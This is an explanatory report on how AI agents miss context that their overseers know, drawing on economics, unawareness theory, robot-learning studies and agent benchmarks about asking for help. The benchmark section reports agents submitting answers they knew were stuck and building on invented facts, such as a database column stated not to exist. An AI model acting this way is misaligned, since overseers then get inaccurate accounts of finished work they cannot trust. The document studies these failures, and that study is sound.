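# What an overseer knows that an AI agent does not: noticing missing context, asking for help and explaining decisions

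## What can an overseer know that an AI agent does not?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a task instead of only answering questions. It may edit files, send messages, place orders or run other programs, sometimes for hours without human input. The overseer is the person or body, such as a programmer or a company, that directs the agent and can correct or stop it. The agent works from a written instruction, the files and tools it can access, and general knowledge from training, while the overseer hears from colleagues, customers and lawyers and knows from years of experience why things are done the way they are. Missing context is a value, constraint or fact that is relevant to the agent's decision and that the overseer knows but the agent does not.

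An agent lacks nearly everything its overseer knows, but most of that does not matter. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough way to score what does. It describes a tool that removes information from complete instructions to test how agents cope without it. A language model rates each removable piece for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and guessability (could the agent infer it from the rest?). Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is criticality × (1 − guessability). A vital detail that any agent would guess scores zero, and so does an unguessable detail that has no effect on the task. The formula is crude, but it identifies information that matters and that the agent can't work out for itself.

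### Values, constraints and facts

Suppose a mail-order company is running short of disk space, and its owner tells an agent to free up space by deleting old customer records. The agent can see file names, sizes, dates and the monthly storage bill. It cannot see that the company's lawyer has put a legal hold on some of the records, which means nobody may destroy them because a court may want them as evidence. It also cannot see that a colleague plans to move the old records to a new system that night, or that the owner would rather keep paying for storage than lose the history of her long-standing customers.

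The hold is an institutional constraint, the migration is a situational fact, and the owner's preference is a value. They differ in who can change them and how long they last. The owner may change her mind about storage costs tomorrow, which would change the right action, but she cannot lift the hold, which binds her too. The migration will be over by morning, so an agent that waited a day would avoid that problem but still face the other two. These categories overlap in practice. A company rule about keeping invoices for ten years is a constraint for the agent, even if someone wrote it to protect something the company values.

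Researchers who test agents sort missing information in similar but not identical ways. Pu and colleagues studied agents' failures on 33 office tasks and divided the missing information into four categories: goals, constraints, inputs and context. Their constraints category includes requests like "List top customers", where the agent doesn't know whether "top" means revenue or number of orders. This example is closer to the owner's preference than to the lawyer's hold. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories: goals, context and constraints. Its constraints cover permitted actions, approval rules and duties to preserve things, so a legal hold would fit exactly.

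Huang and colleagues' results give a practical reason to treat constraints separately from goals and context. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote a complete version of each, plus six versions that each left the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or absent. They then ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its information and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs in all. An unclear or absent goal cut the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points, a figure that includes agents that stopped to ask, since nobody answered them. An unclear or absent constraint cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Part of that second drop comes from the design, because the researchers put forbidden tools within easy reach and judged every run against the full rules, including rules the agent had never seen. Even so,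 a missing constraint is harder for an overseer to notice than a missing goal, because the agent tends to finish the job and do the damage instead of stalling.

### Gaps the agent can name and gaps it cannot

A known unknown is something the agent can name but whose value it does not know, such as which software version a server runs. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Briefing, February 12, 2002* (2002), where he contrasted known unknowns with unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are easier to handle because the agent can look up the answer, estimate how likely each possible answer is, or ask.

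Unawareness is worse than ordinary ignorance because the agent lacks the variable or possibility itself, so it cannot assign a probability. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and gives the example of the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the value of each share, but the buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. The buyer knows that an innovation might add $20 a share, which the owner has never thought of. Each is uncertain whether the event they have in mind will happen, and neither can even wonder about the other event. Schipper adds that people can accept that there may be things they have never thought of, but cannot know that they are unaware of one particular thing. Formal models of unawareness have to respect this property.

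This kind of gap is hard to notice because an instruction with a piece missing often reads as complete. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34". Without the ages, it becomes "Find me all users", which is a complete request for something different. They wanted to test agents on requests that are clearly missing information, so they excluded such cases, which made up 18 of the 233 candidates they created from one set of office tasks. The exclusion is sensible for a test, but the order to delete old records is the same kind of request. If the owner forgets to mention the legal hold, the order still seems complete, and an agent that follows it may delete records that must be kept.

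An overseer may also know the meaning of information that the agent has but can't interpret. Suppose the records under the legal hold carry the tag "LH-3" in one of forty columns. The agent reads the tag, and it may know what a legal hold is, but it doesn't know that the tag marks one.

Any of these gaps can occur with any kind of missing context, as the invented company shows:

| | Known unknown | Unawareness | Fact in hand, significance not inferred |
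|---|---|---|---|
| **Constraint** (the legal hold) | The agent knows that a hold exists but not which records it covers. | The possibility of a hold never enters the agent's planning. | The agent reads the tag "LH-3" and does not know what it stands for. |
| **Fact** (the migration) | The agent knows that a migration is coming but not on which night. | The agent never considers that someone else may need the files. | The agent sees that a colleague opened the old files an hour ago and takes it for routine. |
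| **Value** (customer history) | The agent knows that the owner likes to keep history but not how much she would pay for it. | The agent treats old records as worthless by definition. | The agent has read letters in which the owner mentions a customer's first order, and draws nothing from them. |

Agents can most easily ask about what is in the first column. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the questions asked by models not specifically trained for this task were mostly generic or about things already in the conversation. They tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and o3-mini, which is now old, so the finding is weak evidence of how often current agents do this. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the model's age, because an agent must think of a migration before it can ask a specific question about it.

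### A missing premise and a missing step

An agent that reads the tag "LH-3" on a record and deletes the record anyway may have gone wrong in one of two ways. It may have had no access to anything that explains the tag, in which case it lacked a premise that reasoning alone could not reliably supply. Or it may have read the staff handbook, which lists LH as the code for a legal hold, and missed a step in reasoning even though it had all the premises. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) drew the same distinction for a whole economy in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that if we have all the relevant information, a set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the problem that remains is "purely one of logic".

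A more capable agent will miss fewer steps and guess more premises from clues, such as the letters themselves or the fact that every tagged record concerns the same angry customer. As agents improve, there will be less that only the overseer knows, but an agent's guesses may still be wrong, and some premises leave no clues to guess from.

Inferential distance helps describe how large a gap in knowledge is. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance*, a wiki entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, defines it as the number of steps or concepts that one person must share with another before the point can get across. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, who argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that people systematically underestimate this distance. In his account, early humans lived in bands of at most 200 with no writing, so everyone shared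 the same background. Someone who discovered a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why one should drink water. A modern specialist may be many concepts away from the listener, and typically goes back one step in the explanation when the listener needs two or more. Yudkowsky offers no data for the evolutionary story, but the oasis example is useful anyway because it distinguishes a private fact, which one sentence can pass on, from the shared concepts needed to understand that sentence.

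For a present-day agent, the legal hold is like the location of the oasis, because the model already has the concept and needs only one line from the owner. Her attachment to customer history may be harder to convey. An instruction such as "Keep the important ones" would not be enough, because to apply her preference to records she has not mentioned, the agent would need some grasp of what the company does with old orders, which customers come back after years of silence, and why the staff look them up.

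An agent may find a missing step by thinking for longer, and so may a second AI model that reads the same files, but a missing premise has to come from someone or something that has it. The two failures look the same from the outside, since the records are gone either way.

### Why overseers do not simply say everything

If one line would protect the records under the hold, the owner could have typed it. Carelessness explains some of these omissions, but others have causes that are harder to fix. The oldest account of those causes is about economies.

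Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that no single mind holds all the knowledge a planner would need. He wrote that this knowledge exists as scattered and often contradictory pieces, and that much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a surplus stock or a half-empty cargo ship that a shipper can fill. He included values too, because only the individuals concerned know the relative importance of their goals. Knowledge is scattered in the same way in the invented company. The lawyer knows about the hold, the colleague knows about the migration, and the owner knows what she wants. The company as overseer has all of this knowledge, but the person at the keyboard may not. If an agent asks the owner whether it may go ahead, she could sincerely say yes without ever having heard of the migration.

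Hayek thought that prices convey much of this knowledge in a market. A manufacturer who uses tin need not know why it has become scarce, only that it now costs more. The only price the agent at the mail-order company has is that of storage, which favours deletion. It has no comparable figure for the customer history or for the consequences of destroying evidence. Hayek's remedy was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", but this helps less here because the agent is already on the spot as far as the disk is concerned, and has opened files that the owner has never looked at. Hayek also granted that the man on the spot cannot decide from his immediate surroundings alone and needs information from the wider system.

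The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without being able to say how. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks but cannot use the knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi also recalls the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about. The owner may be in a similar position. She may give a bad rule for which old records matter, yet stop at a name straight away when she sees the list of what is about to be removed. Polanyi thought such knowledge could be partly analysed. Motion studies can identify some of the separate movements in a skill, though always incompletely.

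A common reason an agent lacks context is that people leave out what they think everyone knows. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and take each other to share. Speakers rely on it to understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand while keeping their joint effort low. This works among colleagues. Nobody at the company would mention the lawsuit when asking a colleague to clear the disk, because everybody heard about it at Monday's meeting. But the agent was not at the meeting, so it may not know about the lawsuit when it gets the same request.

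Typing makes the problem worse. Clark and Brennan point out that people use fewer words when they type than when they talk, and that people in different rooms cannot see what the other is looking at. They were writing about letters, telephones and early email, but the same limits apply to instructions typed to an agent. A common sign of understanding in their account, a sensible reply, can also mislead the agent's owner. Someone who answers a question sensibly has presumably understood it. But when an agent replies by listing the oldest files and starting work, it has understood the sentence, and the owner still cannot tell whether it shares the assumptions behind the instruction.

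A human employee given the same terse order would often have caught the problem. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026), a paper on AI software development, makes this point about teams of agents that play manager, developer and tester. When a new request contradicts an old decision, human developers remember the decision and object, but an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones has no basis for objecting. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and an agent with a good record of past decisions would be better able to spot the contradiction. The argument helps explain why short instructions feel safe to people who have spent their careers giving them to other people.

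It is debatable how much of the gap is permanent. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) respond to Hayek by arguing that AI is turning local and tacit knowledge into something a head office can store and copy. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but with detailed sales data the executive can now know better. At the mail-order company, the hold could be recorded in a register and the migration in a shared calendar, and an agent could learn a good deal about the owner's priorities from her old letters. Giving the agent access to these records would then supply much of the missing context. But the register would not yet include what the lawyer said on the telephone ten minutes ago, and the letters may not reveal a preference the owner has never had to form, because the question of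 deleting anything has not come up before.

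## How can an agent tell that it is missing something?

An agent that has never considered a legal hold can look through every file on the mail-order company's disk and find nothing odd, and the deletion will finish without an error message. Any warning has to come from people's reactions to what the agent does, or from signs of what they know in things the agent can already see.

### Learning where the mistakes happen

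*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) defines the problem precisely for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the paper's example, a driving agent has trained in a simulator that contains no ambulances. On a real road it cannot tell a street with an ambulance from the same street without one, so it drives on confidently when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the two streets would still look the same to the agent.

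Several real situations can look the same to an agent. The situation as the agent sees it is a blind spot if an overseer who sees everything would judge the agent's chosen action unacceptable in at least one of those real situations.

If the overseer labelled it correctly, a single 1 therefore proves that s is a blind spot, but no number of 0s can prove that s is safe, because the next street that looks the same may have an ambulance on it. If one such street in a hundred has an ambulance, fifty random checks will find no ambulance about 60% of the time.

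The definition ignores how rare the bad case is. Taken literally, it would make nearly every file deletion in an office a blind spot, since there is usually some situation in which somebody needs the file. An agent needs a probability instead, and the researchers trained their system to estimate one. The agent collects labels in the situations it visits, and a classifier uses them to predict from visible features how likely other situations are to be blind spots. When the estimate passes a threshold, the agent asks for help.

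This only works if the agent's blind spots correlate with something it can observe. The driving agent has no concept of an emergency vehicle, but ambulances have a typical size and colour, so it could learn that it does badly near vehicles like that and ask for help when it sees one, even without knowing why it does badly.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried this in two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It trained only on good fruit, but in the test version some fruit on the right-hand side was bad, and being directly under a bad fruit lost the agent 100 points. The agent could see which side a fruit was on, but not whether it was bad. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes, and in the test version some pipes were made of copper. Flying high near a low copper pipe was dangerous, but the agent could not see what a pipe was made of.

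How the agent got its labels mattered a great deal. In FlappyBird, with an overseer who objected only to serious mistakes, an agent that never asked for help averaged −316 and one that always asked averaged about +13. An agent that learned from the overseer's interruptions asked 14% of the time and scored −125, more than half of the way from never asking to always asking. Another agent watched an expert play and, wherever its own choice differed from the expert's, checked whether that choice would have been acceptable. It asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, which is worse than never asking. The expert flew low from the start, when flying high would still have been harmless, so the agent marked those moments as safe. It then flew high without asking and ran into danger it had learned very little about, because the expert had avoided it.

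Learning from interruptions also has a weakness. The method counts every uninterrupted action as acceptable, which is reasonable when a simulated overseer checks every action. If an owner only glances at the agent's log twice a day, the method would also count actions she never saw as acceptable.

An agent cannot learn to predict its blind spots if they do not correlate with anything it can see. If bad fruit had fallen on both sides of the screen, the agent would have had to ask about every fruit or accept some disasters. If the dangerous situations were scattered without a pattern, labels from one place would not help the agent predict danger in another. The legal hold could be like this. The lawyer picked the records because of one customer's complaint, so an agent that sees only sizes and dates could not learn which files to ask about. It could learn if it also saw customer names or the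 "LH-3" tag, but only after somebody had stopped it from deleting the first few files.

An observer who sees the whole situation can more easily work out what someone else is missing. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for doing this from the other's behaviour. In one test, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it could not see colour. From 100 observations of its choices, the method put 70% probability on the correct explanation, that the agent saw positions but not colours. The method also has to allow for random mistakes. Without that allowance, when the agent made random moves 30% of the time, the method attributed some of those moves to extra blind spots. An overseer who treats every mistake as a sign of missing context would make the same error.

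### Why the agent's own uncertainty is a poor guide

An agent can't tell whether it is missing something by checking how uncertain it is. Suppose the agent at the mail-order company considers three possibilities for an old record: the company needs it for tax, the company needs it for customer service, or nobody needs it. Everything the agent reads suggests that nobody needs the record, and it ends up 99% sure. That figure is only relative to the three possibilities it considered, so it doesn't measure whether the agent has left one out, as it has here with the legal hold.

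Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that the models economists usually use for knowledge cannot represent a person who is unaware of something. Their example is a person who has a house built and never foresees that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. She does not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say she knows that she doesn't know about them.

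The standard model starts with a set Ω of all possible states of the world. An event E, such as "there is a legal hold", is the set of states in which it is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". Dekel and colleagues ask for three properties:

- An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
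- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event E, so K(U(E)) is empty.
- An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

Standard models add that the agent knows everything that is true in all states, or K(Ω) = Ω. This sounds harmless, but it rules out unawareness altogether. Suppose the agent is unaware of the hold. By the third property it is unaware of being unaware. The first property, applied to that unawareness, gives that the agent does not know that it doesn't know it is unaware. But by the second property the agent never knows it is unaware, so "the agent does not know it is unaware" is true in every state. The agent therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, which the standard model forbids. In one line:

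U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The agent is never unaware of anything if economists assume that K(Ω) = Ω. If they instead assume that an agent who knows something also knows whatever follows from it, then an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states to describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. They suggest giving the agent its own, less detailed states, in which "there is a legal hold" is neither true nor false.

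Others have disputed how much the theorem proves. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that it requires the three properties to hold in every state of the model, including states that are there only to describe what the agent believes. They built a three-state standard model in which the properties hold where they should and the agent is still unaware of something. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, also gets a standard model with unawareness, but by revising the assumption that K(Ω) = Ω. So the title of the 1998 paper is probably too strong. But the dispute is about how an outside analyst can describe an unaware agent, and neither reply gives the agent a way to notice what it lacks.

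Fritz and Lederman also distinguish failing to notice something from lacking the concepts to think about it, though people call both unawareness. A police inspector in a Sherlock Holmes story has not noticed that the dog did nothing in the night, but he understands at once when Holmes mentions it. Someone with no concept of a computer could not think about computer prices at all. A language model that deletes the records under the hold is more like the inspector, so a reminder such as "check for legal, privacy and backup issues before deleting" might be enough. The reminder would not help with a rule that exists only inside this company.

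An agent can still suspect in general terms that its list is incomplete, as Schipper noted of people. But that suspicion applies equally to every file on the disk, so it gives the agent no reason to stop at one file rather than another. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) object to filling the gap with an unlimited supply of unnamed hidden variables, because such variables have no explicit meaning, which makes it hard for the agent to ask an expert about them.

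### Learning a new variable from an expert

In an earlier paper, *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), Innes, Lascarides and colleagues built an agent that gets the missing names from an expert. In their example, the agent runs a barley farm. It starts out knowing about soil type and rainfall, it can choose the grain and the fertiliser, and its goals are a high yield and plenty of protein. At first it has no concept of pesticide or fungus, and it doesn't take temperature into account.

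For example, the agent might fertilise a field and get a poor harvest. The expert then tells it that, in the current circumstances, applying pesticide and no fertiliser would have been better. The agent learns from this that pesticide exists. It also provisionally assumes that the advice holds whenever the soil and rainfall are the same, because those are the only circumstances it can see. But the expert may have meant much narrower circumstances, such as a season with many insects.

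Some seasons later the soil and rainfall are the same again, and the agent sprays. This time the expert says that fertiliser without pesticide would have been better. As the agent understands it, this contradicts the earlier advice. The expert is never wrong in this model, so the agent concludes that the two seasons differed in some way it cannot see and asks what was different. The expert answers that the temperature was high. The agent adds temperature to its model and observes it from then on. It drops its earlier reading of the advice but keeps the part that must be true whatever the temperature was, which is that spraying beats what it did the first time in at least one situation with that soil and rainfall.

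The expert doesn't describe the circumstances in full because she would have to list many things the agent has never heard of. If she mentioned only soil and rainfall, her advice might be false. So she says "in the current circumstances" and waits for the misunderstanding to show. She can also introduce at most one new term per message, because a human expert often can't set out everything she knows in advance, and the number of possible causal models grows explosively with each new variable.

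The agent can discover missing values in a similar way. If two harvests look identical in every respect it can observe but earn different rewards, something else must matter. The agent then asks the expert what it cares about besides yield and protein, and the expert might answer bad publicity. This works only if the agent receives the full reward, including the part it does not understand. The agent at the mail-order company receives no such reward, and its disk has the same amount of free space whether or not it has destroyed evidence.

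Innes and Lascarides extended the method to tasks with many steps and proved that, in the long run, the agent's shortfall from the best possible behaviour drops to what the expert will tolerate. In a simulated factory with 14 variables and 14 actions, the agent started out knowing of one variable and four actions, and believing that its only goal was to connect two widgets. It still learned to behave near-optimally. However, the expert's tolerance can leave gaps in what the agent learns. A coffee-fetching robot with a tolerant expert typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because the penalty for getting wet was too small for the expert to mention it.

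The proof assumes an expert who knows everything relevant, cooperates and never makes a mistake. Nobody at the mail-order company fits that description, since even the owner has not heard of the migration. A long-run guarantee also allows bad mistakes along the way. A poor barley harvest is tolerable if it teaches something about pesticide, but the company cannot get its evidence back.

### Contradictory instructions

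Contradictory instructions can help an agent notice that it is missing something, even if the person giving them is fallible. Suppose the owner tells the agent on Monday to delete orders more than seven years old, and on Thursday she stops it from deleting orders of the same age. Anything that affects her instructions could explain the difference, such as the migration, a call from the lawyer, or a customer she likes. The agent can notice that she treated two similar cases differently without knowing why.

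Contradictions between instructions can reveal a missing fact only if that fact changes, or at least differs between cases that the agent compares. If a company has always kept its complaint files because of a legal duty, and the agent has never been told to touch them, no two instructions will conflict. The agent would learn nothing about the duty until it first received an order that breaks it. Contradictions are therefore better at revealing facts that change than constraints that have been in force since before the agent arrived.

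False alarms are common because real overseers are inconsistent. The owner may have changed her mind or misread the list, or a colleague may have typed Thursday's message. The barley agent never has to consider these possibilities, but its question, "What is different this time?", still has a useful answer, even if the answer is "nothing, I made a mistake on Monday".

### Corrections that fit none of the agent's explanations

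One correction can be enough to reveal a gap if nothing the agent knows about could explain it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this idea into a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The robot assumes that people care about some mix of efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Each mix θ gives every movement a cost C, and the robot expects people to choose low-cost movements:

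P(movement | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × C(movement, θ))

The number β measures how closely people's behaviour follows the mix. At β = 0 they seem to move at random, and at very high β they follow it perfectly. Robots usually assume β is fixed, so they treat any correction as evidence for one mix or another. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β together with θ. If the most likely β is low for every mix, then none of the robot's explanations fits the person's behaviour, and the robot can stop and ask.

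Twelve people guided the arm while the robot tried to work out what they wanted. When they were protecting the laptop, which the robot knew about, the robot reached a confident and correct answer from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were keeping the coffee away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no concept of, its confidence was appropriately low for every mix. Then the researchers changed the starting position so that some movements away from the body also led away from the laptop. From those movements, the robot wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop.

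This is a serious failure because the robot had no reason to ask. The same thing could happen at the mail-order company. The owner stops the agent from deleting some records from 2009 because they are the first orders of loyal customers. The agent concludes that she wants to keep the 2009 records, and goes on deleting first orders from 2010.

The method also raised false alarms when people were clumsy or moved more naturally than the robot's formula allowed. Most participants who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the formula called for lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked confusing even though the robot's model included the table. With all 12 demonstrations, the method found the right answer.

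In a separate study, 12 other people corrected the robot while it worked. When they corrected something the robot had no concept of, it performed significantly better if it estimated β than if β was fixed, because it drew fewer false conclusions. When they corrected something it knew about, there was no significant difference. In the unfamiliar cases, the robot still did not learn what people wanted, but only learned less from corrections it could not explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that some robots could discard such corrections entirely, but the robot would then lose its best evidence that it is missing something.

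This kind of misfit reveals values best, because people's corrections reflect what they want. It can also reveal a constraint if the person enforcing it is watching. It can't reveal anything that no one steps in to protect, such as the migration if the owner has never heard of it. It may also become less useful as agents become more capable. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a richer set of hypotheses will more often find one that roughly fits, and will mistake the remaining misfit for noise. A language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any correction, so it may rarely encounter one it can't explain. The researchers propose gathering more, and more varied, human input, since a wrong explanation that fits one correction is unlikely to fit them all.

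### Precautions with no visible reason

People's past behaviour can also contain clues, even if nobody is watching the agent now. The English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton advised him not to remove it until he could say what it was for, because somebody had gone to the trouble of building it and probably had a reason.

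*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns a similar idea into an algorithm. In its example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she did not care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now. For each set of preferences Alice might have, the algorithm simulates how she would have behaved, and it gives the most weight to those that make the present state of the room most likely. The robot then walks around the vase.

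An agent can infer what people want from the state of its surroundings only if careless behaviour would have left a trace. In Shah and colleagues' example, walking on a carpet leaves no mark, so the robot can learn little about carpets this way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that finds a pristine carpet beside a paved path. Footprints would show on that carpet, so the robot can infer that people have deliberately kept off it and that the robot should too.

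Alice must also have had a chance to break the vase for its survival to show that she cared about it. In another room, the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, so its survival was not evidence that she cared, and the robot broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it had to consider routes that passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

Two simpler rules, one penalising change and the other the loss of future options, also saved the distant vase, but both failed when Alice wanted something changed. In one test, she had used a battery to keep a toy train running, and the robot was supposed to do the same without being told. The simpler rules treated using up a battery as damage, while Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred that the train should keep running. It also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because one was missing. This did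 no harm in the test, but elsewhere it might lead a robot to throw good batteries away.

At the mail-order company, the equivalent of the intact vase is a folder that survived every earlier clean-up while everything around it disappeared. Its survival is evidence that somebody acted on a constraint or a value, and the evidence gets stronger with every clean-up. The agent can't learn about the migration this way, because the migration is too recent to have left a trace. It also can't learn that something matters if nobody has ever had to protect it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but have done nothing to maintain.

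The algorithm also covers fewer cases than Chesterton's fence. The researchers programmed the idea of a broken vase into the robot, so it only had to work out how much Alice minded, which is a known unknown. An agent that finds the spared folder may have no idea what kind of reason could explain it, and can't learn the reason from the folder itself.

Most old files survive because nobody got round to deleting them, and some precautions stay in place after the reason for them has gone. An agent that assumed every surviving file was kept for a reason would never free any disk space. Shah and colleagues faced the same conflict, because Alice's inferred preferences usually favour leaving things as they are while her instructions call for a change. Their algorithm adds the two together, using a weight the researchers tuned. They suggest it may be better for the robot to tell Alice about the conflict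 and ask her. At the mail-order company, the agent would have to ask about the folder that every earlier clean-up left alone before it could delete the files those clean-ups had no chance to remove.

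## How often do today's AI agents notice missing context?

A language model has been trained on text about legal holds, data migrations and staff handbooks, so it can suggest far more things that might be missing than a robot arm whose knowledge is limited to tables and laptops. But it may not consider them during a job. Researchers usually test this by removing something the agent needs from a complete task and checking whether the agent asks for it.

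### Finding gaps in the middle of a task

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks. In half of them, the agent changes existing software, and in the other half it writes an SQL database query to answer a question. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each task, for a total of 1,131. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts. For example, one question mentions "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries count as the Middle East, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California schools that names southern ones.

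The annotators' rules required each gap to make a correct result impossible and to have exactly one right answer, which the agent could not guess or find in its files. Elfeki and colleagues then checked that models passed a task at most 5% of the time without help, and that at least one model passed about 90% of the time with all the missing information supplied.

The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A second language model compares each question with the annotators' list of gaps. If the question targets a gap on the list, the tool returns the annotators' answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Vague questions get no answer, and each question can fill at most one gap.

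An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the researchers score the questions as well:

Precision = questions that hit a gap ÷ all questions asked

Recall = gaps filled ÷ all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each fill a different gap. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that asked five questions and filled three gaps would score 60%.

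The scores below date from April 2026, and labs have released stronger models since. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | SQL | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
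| GPT-5.3 Codex | SQL | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |

The solve rates understate how well the agents noticed gaps, because an agent fails the whole task if it misses a single gap. If an agent had a 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, and the chances were independent, it would find all four only 15% of the time. Over three attempts, it would find all four at least once 38% of the time, which matches Claude's score on the SQL tasks. Real gaps are not independent, so the match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how an agent can find most gaps and still solve few tasks.

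At the other extreme, GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per SQL task. A typical task had four gaps, so it could have found at most about a quarter of them, however good its questions were.

Ask-F1 is also only loosely related to success. On the software tasks, Gemini had the best Ask-F1, at about 42%, and Claude had the worst, at 28%, yet Claude solved more tasks. Claude asked 4.7 questions per task and wasted most of them. Whether that is a fault depends on how much trouble a wasted question causes. The owner of the mail-order company would probably accept several needless questions if another one saved the records under the legal hold.

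### Why reading the instruction carefully is not enough

When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests and the ask_human tool, but no access to the database or the business documents, its recall fell from 63% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, since both halves often appear in the request. Missing facts and ambiguities were much harder to spot. An agent that reads "quick pit stops" may reasonably expect the database to define the term, and must check the database to find out whether it does.

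This result comes from one model on one kind of task, but the drop is large. It is evidence against the common practice of having an agent ask all its questions at the start and then work without interruption, because most of these gaps only became visible after the work had begun.

Agents that looked around did not always notice missing context, and the models failed in different ways. The researchers had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures into types. The GPT models mostly formed a wrong belief early and built on it. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to stand for "stable economic conditions", even though the business documents stated that the column did not exist in the live database. Gemini asked more questions on the SQL tasks, 6.6 per task, but many were too broad to get an answer.

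Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report this in 45% of its "alignment" failures, in which an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. Claude had no ask_human tool in those runs. With the tool, the share was still 40%. Each percentage is based on only 20 SQL failures, but the results suggest that noticing a gap and acting on it are separate skills.

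### The same model in different software

Elfeki and colleagues concluded that these patterns come from the models. A follow-up by some of the same researchers complicates this conclusion. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in the commercial harnesses that programmers use. Three of them, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have a built-in tool for asking the user a question, but the agents hardly used it. In some cases the harness strongly discouraged or even prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to doing the work, which is when the earlier experiment suggests that most gaps appear.

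The researchers then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, along with a separate question tool. Codex with GPT-5.5 went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, and from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7. Blunt wording worked best for Codex, such as telling it that it "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 improved only from 3% to 15%. It responded better to a rule against treating patterns in the existing code as answers, because it had been using those patterns as a reason not to ask.

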